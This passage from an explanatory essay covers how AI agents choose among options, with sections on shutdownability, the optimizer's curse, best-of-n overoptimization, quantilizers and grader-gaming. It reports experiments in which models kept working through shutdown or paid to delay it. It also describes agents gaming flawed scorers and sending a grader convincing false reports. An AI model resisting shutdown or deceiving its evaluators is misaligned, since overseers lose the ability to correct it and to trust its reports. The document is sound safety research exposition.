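With four candidates and ε = 0.1, the best-scoring one has a 92.5 percent chance of being chosen and each of the others has a 2.5 percent chance. The rule picks a disastrous option as often as a nearly perfect one that scores just below the best. The filter therefore matters because it removes the restart before the on-call agent chooses. If the restart were still a candidate, the agent would interrupt the shop's orders in about one incident in forty.

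Softmax makes the chance of each option depend on its score:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T), where b ranges over C

T is the temperature, and it sets how much a difference in score matters. For three options with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Score | exp(Q/T) at T = 0.1 | Probability | exp(Q/T) at T = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22,026 | 73% | 2.72 | 42% |
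| 0.9 | 8,103 | 27% | 2.46 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.02% | 1.22 | 19% |

At the lower temperature, the agent almost never takes the worst option but still takes the second-best about a quarter of the time. At the higher temperature, it takes the worst option nearly one time in five. As T approaches zero, softmax approaches always taking the highest-scoring option. Language models use softmax to draw each token, and the "temperature" setting many of them offer is T. Changing T changes what an agent does without changing the network's scores for a given text.

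The upper confidence bound explores without any randomness:

take argmax [Q(a) + c × √(ln t / N(a))]

Here Q(a) is the average result of option a so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried it, t is the total number of trials, and c sets how much the agent explores. The second term is a bonus for options that the agent knows little about. Suppose one repair has averaged 0.80 over 100 trials and another 0.70 over 4. With c = 1, their totals are about 1.02 and 1.78, so the agent tries the second repair. If the second repair kept averaging 0.70, the agent would return to the first after about 44 more trials. This method is sensible for learning which web page people prefer, but risky for repairs to a payment system, because the agent has to try a repair to learn that it breaks the system.

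### Filters that produce cycles

A filter that tests each candidate separately, such as a fixed limit on risk, causes no problems for these rules, but one that compares candidates can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) studied agents that apply a fixed series of comparisons, each removing inferior options. In the simplest case, the first comparison produces a shortlist and the second selects from it.

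Suppose a purchasing agent can buy x for $40, y for $25 or z for $10, and that x has the highest quality and z the lowest. The agent first drops any option that costs at least $30 more than another, then buys the highest-quality option left.

| Candidates | Dropped by the filter | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | none | x |
| y and z | none | y |
| x and z | x | z |
| x, y and z | x | y |

The agent takes x over y, y over z, and z over x. No single set of scores could produce these choices, because x would have to score higher than y, y higher than z, and z higher than x. The fourth row is also odd, because the agent buys x when only x and y are on offer but switches to y when z is added, even though it doesn't buy z.

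If the agent compares two options at a time and keeps the winner, the cycle lets whoever sets the order of the comparisons decide what the agent buys. Starting with x and y, the agent keeps x, then drops it for z. Starting with y and z, it ends with x, and starting with x and z, it ends with y. Running the filter once over the whole set removes the dependence on order, but z can still eliminate x. A fixed budget of $35 would solve both problems because it would exclude x whatever else was on offer.

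People's choices can be cyclic too. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* cites an experiment from 2000 with four alternatives, in which 52 percent of choices showed cycles between pairs. Such choices need not be careless or random. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005), showed that shortlisting produces a testable pattern. For example, if an agent that shortlists picks the same option from each of two sets, it must also pick that option when the sets are merged. An engineer who sees an agent choose in cycles should therefore look for a comparative filter before attributing the cycles to noise.

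### Options without a ranking

In the purchasing example, one option in every pair is preferred to the other. Holton's woman with two job offers prefers neither, but her case differs from an ordinary tie. If she valued the jobs exactly equally, an extra $100 a year from one employer would decide it. The raise probably wouldn't decide it, because she still couldn't weigh the salary against living near her parents. Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this a preferential gap, where an agent prefers neither option and would still prefer neither after some small improvement or worsening of one of them.

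In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two standards for choosing well in such cases. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Suppose the first employer also offers the woman the same job at a lower salary. That offer is neither optimal nor maximal, because the employer's original offer is better. The two original offers are both maximal, but neither is optimal, since neither is at least as good as the other. If she insisted on an optimal job, she would turn both down.

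When an agent can rank every pair of options, any maximal option is also optimal. A program that gives each option a single score always ranks every pair, so it treats 80.1 as better than 80.0 even if nobody could say what the extra tenth means. To leave some pairs unranked, a designer needs a different method, such as keeping separate scores for salary and location and preferring one job offer to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one.

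Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead it through a series of exchanges that leave it worse off. The woman could give up the first job for the second, since she doesn't prefer the first, and then give up the second for the low-paid version of the first. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse offer than she started with. She can avoid this if she remembers what she has given up and never accepts anything worse. An agent with gaps needs a similar memory or some other way of planning ahead.

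### Choosing at random when to be shut down

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to make AI agents safe to switch off. An agent that expects to achieve more of its goal by staying on has a reason to prevent its shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier forum post, Thornley argued that keeping agents from having the means to resist would be difficult and have significant drawbacks, and looked for preferences that would remove their motive to resist.

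Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens to an agent up to its shutdown. Such an agent may prefer making $5 to making $3 before a shutdown on Tuesday, but it has no preference between any trajectory that ends on Tuesday and any that ends on Friday. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

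Thornley argues that such an agent need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between definite shutdown times. Whatever it does, there is at least a tiny chance of each time. It therefore chooses between lotteries over the same possible times, and it can have preferences between those lotteries.

To explain these preferences, Thornley describes a customer who is about to win a free ice cream, with a wheel to decide the flavour. The customer has no preference between the flavours, so they have no reason to accept when the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. In the same way, an agent with no preference between shutdown times has no reason to give anything up to make one more likely, which Thornley calls Neutrality.

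Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown would cost it one paperclip:

| | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the totals for each shutdown time separately. Allowing shutdown gives the higher total whether shutdown comes early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2), so the agent allows it. For larger sets of options, Thornley adds a condition, close to Sen's idea, that the agent never takes an option it likes less than another available one and chooses at random among the rest.

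The agent therefore never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good at every shutdown time and better at one. Thornley thinks this condition almost always holds, because resisting uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient place. Putting several off switches in different places would make this exception unlikely to matter.

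A neutral agent must also be able to do useful work. If one option earns $1 at once and another earns $3 later, the first is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up an option's value at each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. If a dollar counts the same at both times, the quick option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

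The stronger rule makes another of Thornley's exceptions more worrying. Suppose that surviving an attempt to resist would show the agent that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving a half-hearted attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, such an attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10 to 10.01 percent. This is reassuring only if half-hearted attempts rarely work.

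### Training agents to choose at random

The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) reported that it worked for simple agents in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and to boards the agents had not seen in training. The agents collect coins until shutdown, and each board has a button that delays shutdown.

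An agent plays the same board many times in a row, and the reward for collecting a coin of value c in round i is:

r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen a game of this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a game of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the short game in both of its first two rounds. In the third round, choosing the short game again multiplies its reward by 0.9, and choosing the long game multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent gains by varying the length, but it can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier rounds, so its best strategy is to choose at random each time. Dividing by m means it gains nothing by favouring the length with more coins.

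Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by how evenly the agents divided their choices between lengths, with an even split between two lengths scoring 1. Ordinary agents scored 0, and DReST agents scored about 0.75. The DReST agents also collected 74 percent of the coins available for their chosen length, against 64 to 67 percent for the ordinary agents, perhaps because some randomness keeps an agent from memorising its training boards. In multiple-choice versions of the task, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose the best long game 436 times in 1,000 and the best short game 564 times after DReST training. With ordinary training, it always chose the long one.

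### Objections and later results

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality makes agents worse at their work. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more and collect more coins in the extra time. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent presses it about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that they would be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they are jailed, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

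Thornley had already answered a similar comparison with a tax dodger, who makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own standards, though the person using it does. The experiments' measure of usefulness leaves out the user's loss because it compares an agent only with the best possible play for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by "useful", and plan to test whether neutral agents do well by that standard.

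Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's proposal is needed, because Thornley's argument that ordinary agents would resist shutdown applies to agents that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would take it into account. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, three leading models carried on working through a shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Clearer instructions reduced it further. Thorstad's reply is good if an agent's goals are roughly right, but Thornley's proposal is meant for agents whose goals have turned out wrong, and these agents might not care what people ask. The proposal therefore depends on POST being easier to instil than good goals, which nobody has yet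 shown.

Neutral agents might also create other agents that do resist shutdown. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the research team concedes that POST alone does not guarantee against this. But exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and because the original would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, people would have a better chance of noticing.

The latest version of the experiments, from June 2026, tests Neutrality more directly. The team trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to choose at random between a long and a short trajectory. They then gave the models an option not seen in training, which was to make a later shutdown more likely by giving something up. The average probability of accepting fell from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. A fully neutral agent would never accept. In a control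 test where delaying shutdown was better no matter when shutdown occurred, Qwen favoured delaying, as the theory predicts, but Llama was reluctant. Llama may have learned partly to avoid anything that affects shutdown.

These percentages are probabilities that the models assign to labelled options, so what an agent does with them depends on its choice rule. Delaying shutdown was Qwen's most probable option on 59 percent of the test questions before training and on 0.6 percent after, so a trained agent that always took the most probable option would almost never give something up to delay shutdown. But it would also not choose at random between long and short trajectories, so it would have a preference between them in Thornley's sense.

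A low temperature might avoid both problems. At T = 0.25, softmax reduces a 30 percent probability to about 3 percent, but a 49 percent probability only to about 46 percent. If every question resembled the average one, Qwen would rarely pay for a delay and would still choose almost evenly between long and short trajectories.

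## What goes wrong when a system picks the highest-scoring option?

Picking the highest-scoring option works perfectly when the scores are exact, but most scores are estimates. An option can therefore come first because it is good or because the agent has overrated it. The more options the agent compares, the more chance error tends to inflate the top score. The chosen option can then turn out worse than expected, even if the evaluation was unbiased.

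### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the recommended alternative will tend to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of the same alternative would be right on average.

Suppose an on-call agent scores three possible repairs, each truly worth 0. Each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the agent acts on the highest of the three, which is above 0 seven times in eight because it is negative only when all three errors are.

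To find the average winning score, let F(x) be the probability that one score falls below x, and let f(x) be the density of a score at x. All n scores fall below x with probability F(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest score, and its average is:

E[highest score] = ∫ x × n × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(x) dx

| Options compared | Average winning score | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
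| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |

Every repair here is worth the same, so the agent hasn't chosen badly, but it overestimates the value of its choice. That matters if it uses the score to decide whether to act. Suppose it carries out the best repair if the score is above 1 and otherwise pages an engineer. If every repair is worthless, it would act 16 percent of the time with one repair to consider and 82 percent of the time with ten.

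The curse holds even when the options' true values differ and the errors aren't normal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high, because the agent picks the highest score, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate, which is its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate averages zero, because which option is best doesn't depend on the errors, so the winner's average overestimate is at least zero.

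The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before, the agent picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrected. When the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

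Errors shared across options also weaken this effect. If the agent has misjudged how fast the disk is filling, it may overrate every repair by a similar amount, which doesn't favour any of them. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75 percent of the time. If the errors always move together, this falls to 50 percent, and the winner's estimate is right on average.

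### Correcting scores before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose that past repairs have had an average value of m, that their true values have varied around m with variance τ², and that the error in a new score has variance σ². If all the distributions are normal, the best estimate of the repair's value is:

corrected score = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − m)

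With m = 5 and τ² = 4, a familiar repair that scores 8 with an error variance of 1 has a corrected score of 5 + 4/5 × 3 = 7.4. An unfamiliar repair that scores 10 with an error variance of 9 has a corrected score of 5 + 4/13 × 5, or about 6.5. The correction therefore moves the familiar repair ahead of the unfamiliar one.

If the agent has the right values of m and the two variances, this correction removes the curse. A corrected score is a repair's average true value given everything the agent has observed. Picking the highest corrected score adds no information, so it doesn't make that score too high. But the correction changes which repair the agent selects only if the agent trusts some scores more than others or expects more of some repairs beforehand. If m and both variances are the same for every repair, all the scores shrink towards 5 in equal proportion and their order doesn't change.

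Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these probabilities. One answer is to estimate them from many similar options. If the scores of past repairs have a variance of 13 and errors account for 9 of that, the true values have a variance of about 4. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and the blogger's own independent paper, published a year later, both used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates quantities at several levels together. This approach helps much less with a decision unlike any the agent has faced before.

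In Ben-Haim's alternative, the agent sets a minimum acceptable value, c, and picks the option whose score could be furthest wrong, relative to its typical error s, without the option's value falling below c. This is the option with the largest (score − c)/s. With c = 5, the familiar repair gets (8 − 5)/1 = 3 and the unfamiliar one gets (10 − 5)/3 = 1.67, so the agent again picks the familiar repair. If c is above 7, it picks the unfamiliar one, because the familiar repair's score is too close to c. This method doesn't need a prior, but the agent still needs to know roughly how reliable each score is, and somebody has to choose c.

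### Coverage and the selection gap

In tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers can measure how much a system loses at selection. They have a model generate several candidates and check every one. Coverage is the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, which is also what a perfect selector would achieve. The selection gap is the difference between coverage and the share of tasks on which the actual selector picks a correct candidate. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, express the same relationship as a product:

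accuracy = coverage × conversion

Conversion is the share of covered tasks on which the selector picks a correct candidate. Increasing coverage doesn't help if conversion falls by as much. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where conversion fell by more. The study gave language models the comment history of a user of Hacker News, a technology forum, and asked which position the user would take in a new discussion. When Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash produced four deliberately varied predictions, coverage was 73.2 percent, but the model picked the right one on only 34.8 percent of covered tasks, compared with about 25 percent for picking at random. Its overall accuracy was 25.5 percent, slightly worse than the 27.5 percent it got by answering once.

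Choosing by consensus had the opposite problem. The model picked the right position on 81 percent of covered tasks, but its four predictions were so alike that coverage was only 33.8 percent. Several positions in a discussion can sound plausible, and a prediction's wording shows little about whether a particular user would hold that position.

In programming, a selector can search for better evidence. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn compiled programs back into readable source code. The models wrote 100 candidates for each function, in four set-ups that varied the test functions and the form of the input. Among functions with at least one candidate that compiled, a perfect selector would have beaten random selection by 16.3 to 33.4 percentage points.

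Among the rules that didn't require running the code, picking the candidate that the model itself had rated most probable worked best in three of the four set-ups. Where the gap was widest, this raised accuracy from 47.0 to 55.0 percent, while coverage was 80.4 percent. A plausible scoring rule can also be worse than no rule. Accuracy fell to 35.9 percent when the rule was to pick the candidate whose control flow looked most like the input's.

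Choosing among candidates by running them and comparing their outputs with known results came within 0.5 points of a perfect selector on functions from real projects. On short, self-contained functions, this method did no better than the best rules that didn't run the code. Mächtle and colleagues point out that malware analysts rarely have known results to compare with.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight patches for each problem. Model-based critics rejected some, comparators voted on each remaining pair, and the system submitted the patch that won the most pairings, without seeing the hidden tests that determined whether a patch was correct. The system solved 76.4 percent of the problems, compared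 with 67.0 percent for a single attempt. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct patch, was 79.0 percent. In 89 percent of the system's failures, none of the eight patches was correct, so better selection could not have helped.

Generating a correct candidate was also the main limit in Moghe and Chin's *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a system infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Moghe and Chin's system wrote five candidate programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs and ranked them by how well they fitted. The selected answers solved about 95 percent of the puzzles that at least one candidate had solved. Most puzzles were solved by either nearly all the candidates or none, so the choice among them could rarely change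 the result.

| Task | Single or random candidate | Selected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance prediction, varied candidates | 27.5% | 25.5% | 73.2% |
| Decompilation, without running the code | 47.0% | 55.0% | 80.4% |
| Decompilation, running the code | 69.5% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two answers allowed | 46.4% | 57.5% | about 60.5% |

Moghe and Chin's ARC selector and Sunkaraneni and colleagues' SWE-bench selector performed about equally well. The reported figures, 95 percent and 78.3 percent, differ because they measure different things. Moghe and Chin divide the selected accuracy by coverage, which gives 97 percent for the SWE-bench selector. Sunkaraneni and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement over a single attempt the selector achieved, (76.4 − 67.0)/(79.0 − 67.0). On that measure, the ARC selector achieved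 roughly 79 percent, with two chances at each puzzle.

A correct candidate can also lose because the selector can't extract its answer. In a multiple-choice example from Ma and colleagues, the right answer was J. Of eight candidates, three gave A, one gave J, one gave F and three gave no readable answer, so a majority vote chose A. Their method completes and reformats candidates before selection, without changing the selector. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, it raised a small model's accuracy from 5.6 to 19.2 percent. Random guessing among the test's four options would score about 25 percent, so the form of the model's answers probably caused many of its original failures.

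When a system selects several options together, the highest-ranked ones can also miss much of what the full pool covers. In *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), a model proposed criteria for marking legal reports, and a system that had not seen the experts' own list ranked them. The full pool contained 87.6 percent of the experts' criteria, but the top 60 contained only 34.9 percent. A selector that knew the experts' list could have covered the same 87.6 percent with 60 criteria.

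The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so two versions of the same requirement could both rank highly even though the second added nothing. Scoring options separately misses this overlap, so the selector needs to account for what each criterion adds to those already chosen. The test covered only four tasks and used a language model to determine which criteria matched.

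### Selectors with weak evidence

More candidates can't replace evidence about which one is good. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose one of 100 actions is harmful and nothing indicates which. A generator that picks at random will almost always supply a good action, but no selector can tell the good actions from the harmful one, however many samples it receives.

Better evidence does improve selection, even when the candidates stay the same. In another SWE-bench test, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of patches fixed and gave the comparator access to the surrounding code. Its chance of preferring a correct patch to an incorrect one rose from 54 to 59 percent, counting ties as half, and the share of problems solved rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent.

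Majority voting can make a comparator that is only slightly better than chance reliable if its errors are independent. For example, if each comparison is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 101 comparisons is right about 98 percent of the time. But several judgments from one model are likely to share the same mistakes. In the main SWE-bench test, using three votes per pair instead of one raised the success rate only from 75.48 to 76.16 percent, and further votes added little.

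Many important choices can't be checked by running a test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked language models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They had experienced researchers score AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements and then score the proposals again. The final set of 92 pairs includes only judgments that the researchers felt strongly about, with a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale, so these should be among the easier choices.

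The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 percent. Each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. The test has only 92 pairs, too few to show reliably which models judge proposals better.

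A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might well improve both the researchers' judgments and the model's. But the results are a poor basis for having a model generate a thousand research proposals and pursue the one it rates highest. Taking the majority of repeated judgments might not help either. If a judge is right only 45 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 101 judgments is right about 16 percent of the time.

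### When more candidates make the choice worse

Best-of-n sampling generates n candidates and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. If the scorer's errors are only random noise, a larger n usually still helps. Suppose true values and errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's true value then averages 1.09 with 10 candidates and 1.77 with 100. Its score averages twice its true value, so the agent overestimates the winner, but the agent's choices still improve as n grows.

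A systematic flaw in the scorer is more dangerous. Suppose a scorer gives ordinary repairs their exact values, which are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One candidate in 1,000 silences the alarm without fixing anything. The scorer gives this candidate 100 because the alarm has stopped, but its true value is −10.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of selecting the false repair | Average true value of the selected candidate |
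|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.42 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.13 |

At first, more candidates give the agent better ordinary repairs to choose from, but later they mostly give it more chances to find the flaw. The average score rises throughout, so an engineer who looked only at scores would think the agent was improving.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same pattern in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022). They used a large model's scores in place of true human preferences, trained smaller models to imitate it, and selected answers with the smaller models. As n grew, the true score rose at first and could then fall while the imitation's score went on rising. They fitted the true score with this curve:

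true score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit, and β sets how quickly the scorer's flaws erode it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly with the number of candidates n, from 1.18 at n = 10 to 2.43 at n = 1,000, a system that compares ten candidates may not reach the peak. Larger imitation models generally did better.

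Whether the true score must eventually fall depends on how large the rare errors are. "Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, considers models trained to get high scores while staying close to their original behaviour. If extreme errors are common enough, such a model can get an arbitrarily high score without being any more useful than the original. If extreme errors are very rare and unrelated to true value, the model can still improve. The scorers they measured seemed to be of this safer kind.

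In "Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" (2025), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues proved that best-of-n can exploit a scorer's flaws when n, the number of candidates, is large, even if it does well at an ideal n. Nobody knows the ideal n without knowing those flaws. Their alternative draws at random from candidates above a threshold, favoring higher scores, and they proved that extra candidates don't make it worse.

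Recent tests with few candidates show a milder problem, in which critics fail to distinguish between candidates rather than choosing a dangerous exception. On GSM-Plus, a set of mathematics questions, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that pairwise comparison recovered 77 to 80 percent of the available improvement with two, four or eight candidates. Critics that judged each candidate separately recovered less as the number of candidates grew, because they more often gave several candidates the same top score. The share of questions with such a tie rose from 56 to 93 percent.

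### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's "Quantilizers" (2016) proposes limiting how hard an agent pursues its scores. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the repairs experienced engineers make. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.1 and 1,000 repairs drawn from the distribution, it would pick one of the top 100.

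This limits harm even if nobody knows what is wrong with the scores. An action with probability p in the trusted distribution has a probability of at most p/q under the quantilizer. Let h(a) be the harm from action a, which is never negative. Then:

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

Suppose the repairs in the last example come from a trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer selects the false repair 1 percent of the time, and its choices have an average true value of 1.64. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since drawing n candidates can't make any action more than n times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. With n = 10, it also selects the false repair 1 percent of the time, but its choices average only 1.42.

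The guarantee weakens as q falls. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks a false repair 10 percent of the time. With q = 0.001, the top of the distribution contains only false repairs, so the quantilizer always picks one. An engineer therefore has to choose a q much larger than the probability of a harmful action in the trusted distribution, without knowing that probability exactly.

The trusted distribution also has to be safe enough to begin with. If engineers delete logs without checking them in 5 percent of incidents, and deletion scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do the same in half of incidents. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a brilliant repair that engineers almost never make, so people would give up some of the benefit of a capable agent.

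Quantilizing also gives weaker protection over a long series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires five specific actions in a row. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can make each action ten times as likely, and the whole sequence 100,000 times as likely. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the limit at ten times, but it requires a trusted distribution of such plans.

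### Accepting what is good enough

A satisficer accepts an option whose score reaches a threshold, so it seems less likely to seek extreme scores. In the repair example, suppose the agent draws repairs from the trusted distribution one at a time and takes the first that scores at least 1.5. It picks the false repair 1.5 percent of the time, and its choices have an average true value of 1.76.

But this agent is effectively a quantilizer. About 6.8 percent of the repairs score at least 1.5, and drawing until one passes has the same result as drawing once from that top 6.8 percent. The agent is safe because it draws candidates from a trusted distribution. If it searched for high scores in some other way, the threshold alone would not protect it, and a threshold of 50 would admit only the false repair.

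Satisficing doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse either. If every repair is worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the first score above 1 will average 1.53, which is almost the same overestimate as from picking the highest of ten scores.

Stuart Armstrong raised a deeper objection in "Satisficers Want to Become Maximisers" (2011). A capable agent's options may include building a maximiser, which is an agent that pursues the highest possible score, or turning itself into one. If U is the satisficer's measure of success, Armstrong argues that in general:

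E[U, given a maximiser of U] ≥ E[U, given a satisficer of U]

A maximiser can be expected to do at least as well by that measure, so a satisficer can easily reach its threshold by creating one, and nothing in its rule counts against doing so.

The argument shows that satisficing permits creating a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests. An on-call agent that considers the least drastic repairs first may enlarge the disk and stop before it considers creating a maximiser. A very demanding threshold increases the danger. If the agent must be 99.99 percent sure that the shop will never go down again, handing the job to a maximiser may meet the threshold when no ordinary repair does.

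A filter could forbid the agent from modifying itself, but it would also have to cover writing a new program or giving another system the same goal. For a single decision, a quantilizer works better because it makes creating a maximiser at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution. Engineers fixing a disk almost never create one.

### Optimising a grader's verdict

In "Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans" and related posts (2022), Alex Turner objects to designing agents that look for whichever plan a grader, such as a model of a human reviewer, will rate highest. Such an agent has a reason to find plans that mislead the grader, and a more capable agent will be better at finding them. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands this, because it would have to correctly judge every plan the agent could think of.

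Turner illustrates the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard, and the other cares about what the mother would judge to be hard work. They may behave alike while the second child has no way to fool her, but if a way appears, only the second child has a reason to use it. Similarly, an on-call agent could aim to keep the shop running, or it could aim to have a reviewer approve its repairs, in which case a false but convincing report would serve its aim as well as a repair.

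Turner distinguishes between using an evaluation and aiming at it. Any agent that compares plans must evaluate them somehow, but it need not aim for a high score. Someone who wants a good dinner may choose a restaurant by its reviews, but won't look for one with forged reviews, because that wouldn't get them a good dinner. An agent that cares about the shop has a similar reason to avoid plans that would only fool its own judgment.

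This removes the motive to deceive a grader, but the agent can still make honest mistakes. If it sincerely wants to keep the shop running, generates 1,000 repairs and picks the one it rates highest, it can still select the false repair. Turner expects a sensible agent to know about this danger and avoid searching for plans that merely look extraordinary. It would still need to correct its scores, check its top choice against independent evidence, or consider fewer candidates. Turner's proposal also requires a training method that makes an agent care about the shop rather than about the verdicts used to train it, and people can only judge which they have produced by examining the agent's behaviour and internal workings.

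## When should an agent stop deliberating, and when should it reconsider?

Correcting scores and checking the top candidate take time, and the on-call agent's disk keeps filling while it deliberates. Its best option may disappear if it takes too long, but it may never finish anything if it keeps reopening its choices. The agent needs a way to tell when to stop deliberating and when to reconsider a choice.

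### Plans that rule out options

Holton asked what choosing adds to judging, whereas Bratman's work is mostly about what happens after a choice. Someone who intends to go to a meeting works out how to get there, ignores invitations that clash with it, and makes other plans on the assumption that they will be there. The intention gives them a definite problem to solve and removes many options from consideration. It can also leave details open, as when a person decides to buy a book today without deciding how to pay for it.

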